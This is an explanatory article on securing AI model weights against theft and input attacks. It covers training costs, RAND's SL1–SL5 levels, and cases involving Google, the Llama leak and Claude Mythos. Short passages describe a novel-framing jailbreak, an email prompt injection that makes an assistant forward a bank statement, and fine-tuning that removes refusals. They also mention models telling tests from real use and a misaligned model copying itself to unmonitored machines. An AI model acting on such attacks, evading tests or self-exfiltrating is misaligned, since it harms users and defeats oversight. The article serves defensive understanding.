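# Securing AI models against theft and adversarial attack

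## What a trained model is, what it costs and how it can be copied

AI model security is the part of computer security that aims to stop outsiders from stealing trained AI models or making them misbehave. Researchers were studying attacks that make models misbehave before today's chatbots existed. Theft became a serious concern later, when a single model began to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

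A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. A comparatively short program turns a piece of text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In training, the developer runs the model on a very large amount of text, measures how far its predictions were from the words that actually followed, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later rounds of training, on examples of good and bad answers, teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Anyone who has the complete set of weights has the model, although nobody can point to the weight that holds a particular fact.

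Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes (GB) and fits on a large memory stick. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take up 3.6 terabytes (TB), which still fits on one portable hard drive. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, so the larger figure only illustrates the scale. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the smaller file would take just under two minutes to move and the larger one about 48 minutes.

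### The cost of training and the cost of a copy

One of the more detailed public estimates of the cost of a single training run is for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that the run took 246 million hours of work on H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. At rental prices of roughly $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. A second calculation, based on the wear on purchased chips plus electricity, gave the same total. However, both calculations use the same count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't show that the count is right.

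Epoch AI had projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. In July 2026, the most expensive run in its database was still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The database covers only some models, so the true record may be higher.

The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a company spends on computing to develop its models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models it didn't release. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6%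 and 12.3%. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three. Spending has since grown a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, although that sum includes the cost of serving customers.

By comparison, copying the model takes a hard drive and less than an hour of network time. If the drive costs $500, it costs about a millionth as much as Grok 4's final training run.

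A thief who has the file still has to run it, which is the main expense. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 3.6 TB of weights would fill 45 of them. Six standard eight-chip servers would hold the weights and leave a little memory for running the model. At the same $2 or so per chip-hour, they would rent for about $100 an hour, or about $840,000 a year. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, and a state could afford it easily. But it pays for only one running copy, and a company that wanted to serve the public would need a great many.

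Software is less of an obstacle, because programs for serving large models, such as vLLM, are free to download. The thief also has to know how the weights fit together (how many layers there are, and which block of numbers belongs where), but Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that common software arranges weights in memory so regularly that the structure can be reconstructed from the raw bytes alone. The thief therefore needs competent engineers, but not the model's original developers.

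The same paper explains why developers cannot just lock the file away. A model has to sit in a chip's memory to answer anyone. During training it stays on a few tightly managed clusters. Once it goes into service, the developer copies it onto many chips, often rented ones in other companies' data centres, and leaves it there for long periods. Jain and colleagues stress that the developer then controls the software but not the machines, the cables between them or the neighbouring customers. Some chips offer confidential computing, a hardware feature that restricts which programs may read the memory, but the weights still sit there unencrypted. Jain and colleagues propose their own defence, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, and the memory-reading attacks they cite come from research papers. Still, there are many ways to steal a model, including through an employee with access,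 a break-in over the company's network, or tampering with hardware in somebody else's building. RAND, an American research institute, grades developers' protection on five security levels, based on how strong an attacker it could stop. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without touching the file, by training another model on its outputs, which is known as distillation.

### Who would want the weights

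A commercial rival is the obvious suspect but may not be the most likely thief. Jain and colleagues write that a competitor could reuse or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the original developer's advantage. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee argues nearly the opposite, that a thief would struggle to make money from selling public access because the original developer has more chips and lower costs per user. Banerjee's argument is more convincing for any thief short of chips. A large technology company with its own data centres could match the developer's costs, but it would have to hide that it was selling a stolen model. The developer could check for this by training the model beforehand to give a recognisable response to a secret passphrase, then trying the passphrase on the suspicious product.

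Weights also give away less than one might expect about how to build the next model. They reveal the architecture, in Banerjee's account, but not much of the method behind it. That matters if Denain and Wu are right that most of the money goes on finding out what works. A rival who learned the findings could rebuild the model for a fraction of the original cost, and keep improving it; a rival with only the file has a product that starts to age at once. (Anyone able to steal the weights, Banerjee adds, has probably taken many of the research secrets too.)

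States have better reasons to steal a model, because an intelligence service needs only enough chips to run it for its own analysts, hackers or censors and does not have to undercut OpenAI's prices. Banerjee sees decent value in an unreleased model if its developer is using it internally to speed up research. If the model made research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it could get the same boost. A state might also buy a stolen model from another state. Banerjee guesses at prices above $100 million but doubts the guess, since the file is worth much less if freely downloadable models are only a few months behind.

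People in the field take the threat from states seriously. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. A national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights ranked eighth. The reasoning is that a few private laboratories face attackers that no company can handle alone.

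Criminals already use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of this doesn't require theft, because public models are good enough. Stolen weights would give criminals a stronger model that they could sell, and that would answer any request without their being reported. An activist might also steal the weights and publish them on principle. Banerjee thinks this is very unlikely, but it would be hard to undo, because everyone else on the list would then have the model for free.

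### What a stolen model leaves behind

When a customer uses a model through its developer's service, filters check the request and the answer and block those that look dangerous. The service also keeps logs, and the company can close the account of a customer who keeps asking how to culture a pathogen. These controls run as separate software on the developer's machines and are not part of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who stole the weights of one of these models would not get the safeguards that run outside them.

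A stolen model keeps its refusals, because training built them into the weights, but further training can remove them. The thief can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples that answer requests it used to decline. This changes the weights a little and weakens the refusals, while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact. It takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training run, and people have done it many times to models with openly published weights. The owner also cannot recall a stolen copy or repair flaws discovered after the theft.

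### Attacks through the input

The other kind of attack takes several forms, all of which leave the file in place and work through the model's inputs.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. A few stickers on a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore, can lead an image model to classify it as a speed limit sign.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model refuses to give instructions for making a poison, but writes them out when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the recipe to an apprentice. Developers trained their models against this trick long ago, and attackers now use others.

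In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, one message tells the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address, and the assistant does so. This can happen because a language model receives the user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

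It may seem odd that changes too small to notice can overturn a model's answer. A toy image classifier shows how. Say it computes a score from the brightness values x of a picture,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

and answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero. An attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε, downward where the weight w is positive and upward where it is negative. The score then falls by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …). Each change is invisible, but they all push the same way, and a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If ε is 0.01, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the weights average 0.01 in size, the score drops by about 15. Real networks are not simple sums, but over short distances they behave enough like them for the same approach to work. The place of w goes to the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the output changes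 as each input value changes.

### How theft makes input attacks easier

An attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradient exactly, which is called white-box access. Ordinary customers have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and see outputs. A black-box attacker has to find weaknesses by trial and error, and every attempt costs money, leaves a trace in the developer's logs and may get the account banned. With the weights on a private machine, the attacker can compute which changes to an input look most promising, try millions of them unobserved, and use only the successful ones on the real service. Losing the weights therefore also makes the copy the company still runs easier to attack.

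Attackers without the weights can get part of this benefit by practicing on a different model, because an attack found on one model sometimes works on another. Researchers call this transfer. The usual explanation is that models trained on similar data rely on similar patterns, so an input that exploits one of those patterns can fool both. Transfer is unreliable, and an attack that works every time on a freely downloadable model may fail on a commercial one. A stolen copy removes this uncertainty about the model itself, but it does not include the filters around the model, and it becomes less useful for testing attacks whenever the developer retrains.

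Adversarial inputs can also help attackers steal models. AI companies increasingly let AI agents, models that can use tools and take actions on a computer, work inside their networks. A prompt injection in a document that such an agent reads could make it act for an attacker, with an insider's access to valuable files. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI systems attacking the infrastructure that hosts them fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since a badly aligned model might copy itself to unmonitored machines.

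### What a red team does

A red team is a group of people, or increasingly of programs, with permission to attack a system and find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. An AI red team might spend weeks trying to get a model to give dangerous instructions, or hiding commands in web pages to see whether an agent follows them.

Red teaming differs from running an automated benchmark, which is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 990. The score of 99% is useful for comparing models because every model is tested on the same requests. A red team would look at what the ten failures have in common and use that to get the model to comply with some of the other 990. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a model can have a high average score on fixed questions and still be easy to break. Bengio and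 colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which is a problem for benchmarks and can affect red teams too.

A penetration test is closer to red teaming, but it targets a company's network. The testers look for an unpatched server, a weak password or an employee who will click on a link, and they succeed when they reach something they should not. The flaws they find usually have a definite fix. When a red team finds a jailbreak, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, then test whether a reworded version still works. A penetration test is the better way to check whether someone could steal the weights, but testers learn very little from it about how the model would respond to a hostile email.

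People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, and some use "red-teaming" for all of them. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second on the list of cost-effective priorities in Gekker and colleagues' exercise. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI laboratories, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. A specification is still needed because, without an agreed one, a developer's statement that it has red-teamed a model could refer to two contractors working for a week or to a specialist team with the weights and several months.

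## Theft and leaks by people who had access

In the best documented losses so far, employees, approved researchers or suppliers' contractors went beyond the access they had been given. What they obtained varied widely. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Someone who copies know-how, such as chip designs or training methods, still has to build a model but may be able to do so sooner and more cheaply. Someone who uses a model without permission gets only its answers, because the weights stay on the owner's servers, and the owner can cut off that access.

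### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued on and off until 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

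The files described Google's TPUs (AI chips the company designs), the machines and network cards that go with them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. All seven categories of trade secret in the charges concern hardware or the software that runs it, not model weights. The Justice Department put the number of files at more than 500 in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025, while The Wire China puts the prosecutors' figures at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. The prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

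In June 2022 a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. A document he sent to colleagues there in November referred to their experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

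Google had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged employees' file transfers and ran data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material leaving the network. It also compared login locations with where employees had used their badges, and limited network access for staff travelling in China. Ding's method got past the data loss prevention software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, probably because a PDF made from pasted notes no longer looked like the original file.

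On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, from 2022 and 2023, only after it learned around 29 December that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when he was in China.

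Google had held the first of this evidence in its records for 19 months. A search on 8 December, when the company already knew that Ding had moved files to a private account, would probably have found it. The delay mattered because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after the interview.

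It is less clear how far Google followed the principle of least privilege, under which employees can open only what their work requires. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. They also argued that some documents had no confidentiality notice and that patents had already made some of the information public (Poritz, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*). The jury only had to find that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and a company can meet that test with fairly loose permissions. Tighter permissions might have reduced the loss, because Ding's duties included software for GPUs, AI chips that Google buys from another company, while at least three of the seven categories of secret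 concerned Google's own TPUs. A background check at hiring would not have helped, because the job offer from Rongshu came three years later.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too little. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to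 one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, slightly more than a year of the salary Rongshu had offered him. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex) reports that he is appealing.

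### Guarding know-how

Know-how is hard to guard because staff need it every day and even a small part can be useful to a rival. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines one kind of know-how, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include anything from a new model architecture to a way of cleaning training data. Most of what Ding took concerned hardware and so falls outside the report's definition, but a thief would try to steal either kind of information in much the same ways.

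Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A thief with enough chips, data and engineers can use a stolen method in every later model. Without those resources, the thief may do best to sell the method to somebody who has them.

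A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but an important method may be spread across code, design documents, chat messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal it in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of getting at such knowledge. Six are not in RAND's earlier work on weights, including reading a screen over somebody's shoulder and coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human sources, and thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These ratings come from yes-or-no judgments rather than a count of real thefts, so they are better evidence of what specialists fear than of what happens most often.

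Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. They set out five levels, modelled on RAND's scale for weights. At level 2, teams avoid sharing sensitive work more widely than necessary. Level 3, aimed at insiders and organised criminals, adds formal compartments, software that looks for unusual behaviour by employees, and controls on copying text and capturing screens. Controls on copying would have made Ding's use of Apple Notes harder. Level 4, aimed at the regular operations of leading state hackers, includes mandatory holidays, because irregularities can surface when the person responsible is away. At level 5, nobody could work remotely on the protected methods, and some staff might live on site.

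The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the more burdensome measures at higher levels. Both sides generally accepted that these measures would improve security and slow research, but they disagreed about whether the added security justified the delay. Researchers often make progress by combining findings from several teams. Strict compartments prevent that, so a company that adopted them would lose some of the progress it was trying to protect.

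### The Llama weights on 4chan

Meta's 2023 leak did involve weights. On 24 February 2023 the company announced LLaMA (later written Llama), a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta considered each application individually. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. However, approved researchers received the weight files, and from then on only the licence restricted them from sharing the files with others.

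On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to delete. The four models took up about 235 GB in total. Someone also proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page. A week later Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published a free program that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

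Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it kept giving the models to researchers. It sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, sites where programmers share code and models, but could not remove the copies on private machines. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the files. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the models.

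Vetting is a weak defence when many people receive the file. If Meta had sent the weights to 1,000 researchers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Meta could instead have let researchers use the models on its own servers, where it could log what they did and close accounts. But the researchers could not then have freely examined and altered the weights, which was much of the point of the release. Marking each copy differently can help trace a leak but does not prevent one. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a watermarked copy of an older model.

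In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta had business reasons to want outside developers to build on its models, so the leak may not have caused this decision. Two years later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. By then the leaked weights were nearly worthless, because much better ones were free. The leak would have been far more serious if Meta had had good reason to keep the model private.

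### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited number of companies for testing because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Citing documents and an unnamed source, Bloomberg reported that the group used a contractor's access and a guess at the model's online address. A second-hand summary, techyes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026), adds that the guess was based on information about Anthropic's other models from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers. The contractor's access was probably the more serious weakness,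 because a well-designed service blocks unauthorized users even if they know its address.

At the time, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed only that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). The company had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's systems.

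In August Anthropic published a risk report that described a similar incident. After an outside tip in April, the company had confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which pay people to rate and correct models' answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and this access remained open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

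The two reports may describe the same event. Both involve contractors and Mythos Preview, Anthropic heard about both in April, and the outside tip could have been a reporter's question. But Bloomberg described forum members who guessed an address, and Anthropic described contractors at data-labelling firms who obtained a key through a flaw. Unless Anthropic connects the two, it is safer to treat them as separate reports that may overlap.

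Neither report involves stolen weights. The users sent requests to a model on machines they did not control, and Anthropic or its supplier could end their access by cancelling a key or an account. But a few weeks of access to a model that is good at finding software flaws could do lasting damage, because users who lose access still know about the flaws the model found.

The August account again shows the limits of logging, because Anthropic learned of the problem from outside even though a service can record every request made with a key. Least privilege would have meant issuing keys that worked only for the models a contractor had been hired to rate. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its previous risk report, in February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors on these suppliers' platforms worked with Anthropic's models every day.

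### Thefts that nobody has reported

No AI company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Llama's weights leaked after Meta had shared them with outside researchers, and the model that leaked from Mistral's customer was an old one.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner does not find anything missing. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and its board, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

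The cases that became public also had unusually visible culprits. Ding advertised his company to investors, the Llama leaker posted a link on a public message board, and somebody who knew about the Mythos group talked to a reporter. An intelligence service would do none of these things. The weights of a large model take up much more space than Ding's PDFs, though, so their transfer should be easier to notice if someone is monitoring the network.

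## RAND's security levels and where AI companies stand on them

An intelligence service would have many more ways to get a model's weights than Ding or the Llama leaker had. RAND's report on protecting weights (2024) listed those ways, estimated which attackers could use them, and set out what a company would have to do to stop each kind of attacker. It also introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that people in the field now widely use.

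### How RAND made its estimates

Five RAND researchers wrote the report with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. They interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half of the experts had therefore worked at leading AI companies, which helped them judge what was practical, but some would also have had to carry out the recommendations.

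RAND listed attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights or help to copy them. It looked for a case of each method being used successfully against a real system. If it found none, it kept the method only if several experts knew of secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work.

The final list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Some are routine hacking methods, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or attacking a server that nobody has updated. Others avoid the main defences, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. The list also covers compromised suppliers, bribed employees, spies who apply for jobs, wiretaps, and physical intrusions up to a military takeover. Only five vectors are specific to AI, including distillation and inputs that cause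 the software around a model to run an attacker's code. Many of the methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND also sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skills behind them. The classes describe operations rather than attackers, because the same intelligence agency may put much more effort into one target than another. OC1 covers hobbyists, and OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that such a country gives top priority.

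The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained.

Attackers with more resources have better odds of exploiting a software flaw. An amateur can try flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, hoping the target has not installed the update. This takes very little expertise because ready-made toolkits such as Metasploit automate the search. Criminal groups may also have a zero-day, a flaw that the maker has not fixed because it does not know about it. Leading states have many zero-days and can reuse them against multiple targets. Prompt software updates therefore greatly reduce an amateur's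 chances but have little effect on a state with a stock of zero-days.

Eavesdropping on hardware is harder still. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, and a spy with the right instruments can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is processing. RAND generally put a defence into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Its defences against this eavesdropping first appear at SL4, which suggests that the experts thought amateurs and criminals had almost no chance of doing it. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals could miss all eight.

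These scores are expert estimates, not measured success rates. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND had to judge what the central estimate was. The experts agreed much less about state attackers, for whom the estimates matter most, than about amateurs and criminals.

The RAND researchers thought the scores might be too low. Many national security experts told them that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a count of public cases would miss most of them. Relying on development costs can also make the scores too low. It might cost $500,000 to develop a way into a popular web browser, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it again. On the other hand, the scores assume a target with only basic defences, and a leading AI company should be harder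 to break into.

### What each level requires

Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 operations. RAND lists measures for every level, and each list includes everything from the levels below.

| Level | Operations it should stop | How the company keeps the weights | How it tests its own security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attacks | On internal systems, encrypted where practical | Internal reviews |
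| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers | Only on servers, never on employees' devices | Mandatory outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In central storage, behind software that makes copying hard | An elite outside red team and continual penetration tests |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | In isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Testers who know how intelligence agencies work, and staged attempts to steal the weights |
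| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except for copies in service | An active search for unknown flaws in critical systems |

SL2 mostly requires a company to apply well-known security practices everywhere. The company encrypts the weights whenever it moves them and tracks every copy on its network. Staff log in with physical security keys for sensitive work, and the system records what they do. Outsiders have to review the company's security. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

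At SL3 the company must assume that an attacker may already be inside or may know of an unfixed flaw. It lets fewer people reach the weights and gives them a narrow software interface that lets them use the model but not easily copy it. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Staff and software monitor for unusual behaviour, guards sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, and the security team sets up decoy systems to catch intruders.

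SL3 requires an external red team that is among the best available. The team needs substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test what a dishonest employee could do. This is much more demanding than paying a firm to scan the network from the internet. Such a team might have found the weakness that Ding used at Google.

At SL4 the company builds the most important protections for the weights into hardware, including a cap on outgoing data, instead of relying on ordinary software. It also uses confidential computing to protect the weights while the model is running. Nobody may bring a phone near the machines that store the weights. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself, and red-teamers continually look for new ways to attack the interface to the weights. RAND also wants the company to vet its investors, test employees' integrity from time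 to time, and put preventing leaks above its other goals. Some of these measures would be unpleasant to work under, and many would slow research.

In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5. A company can disconnect a stored copy of the weights from the outside world, but the copies that answer customers need some connection. RAND recommended developing special hardware for these copies, with an interface that allows little beyond running the model. It thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. A later draft standard is an attempt to work out the details.

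RAND also asks for independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. As an illustration, if each layer stopped nine attackers in ten, one attacker in 100 would get through two layers, one in 10,000 through four and one in 100 million through eight. This calculation assumes that the layers are independent, which they are not if one administrator can switch them all off.

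The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a sharp reduction was unnecessary or unworkable. Confidential computing was not ready in mid-2024, but the experts overwhelmingly agreed that companies should adopt it once it was.

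RAND intended these lists as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. As a result, "SL3" can mean either that a company has adopted the measures on the SL3 list or that its security would actually stop a criminal syndicate. A company could adopt nearly everything on the list and still have its weights stolen from one badly protected copy.

### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

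Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered that far too little against a country like China, and said that she and others had been warning about it for years. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, objected to the gap between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports her argument that they could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

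Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because outsiders can read what a company publishes and interview people who know it, but they cannot check whether its access rules work or whether someone left a copy of the weights in the wrong place. Undisclosed defences or flaws could make the true level higher or lower than the rating. The reply therefore weakens the evidence for an exact rating, but it is not evidence that Anthropic could keep out a leading state.

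Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier AI companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. These judgments add only modest support because they may rest on much the same public information. Anthropic's own account of its security is better evidence.

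### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic has its own scale of safeguards, and its current standard for protecting weights is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is not the same as RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced the standard in May 2025, it aimed the weight protections at non-state attackers and warned that the first version would almost certainly have faults.

The company's risk report of August 2026 kept a similar scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, explains that the protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excluded both state attackers who string together new zero-days and sophisticated insiders. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of defending against these groups.

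The same report listed ten controls:

- limits on how much data can leave the network in a given time
- approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights
- a list of permitted programs, with all others blocked
- physical security keys for logging in
- checks that a device is authorised
- restrictions on where staff can store data in the cloud
- a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts
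- a network divided into separate segments
- central monitoring that looks for unusual activity
- automatic rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations

Someone who stole an engineer's password would still need a physical key, an authorised device, an approved network location and a second person's consent. The thief would then have to get a very large file past the data limit.

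The controls span several RAND levels. Physical keys are an SL2 measure, approval by several people belongs to SL3, and strict lists of permitted programs first appear at SL4. RAND also requires the data limit at SL4 to be built into hardware, and the published list does not show whether Anthropic's is. The list also does not show how well the controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted them and did not reveal which six. It had good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but readers cannot tell whether a caveat concerns a small exception or a large gap.

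Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters for the December ratings because RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminals. Anthropic may be able to stop an ordinary disgruntled employee and still fail against an administrator who knows the system well. It does not claim to stop every insider, so its own account is consistent with a rating at or just below SL3. The group it excludes could also be fairly large, because some staff at the outside data centres that run its models may have access that would make them insiders too.

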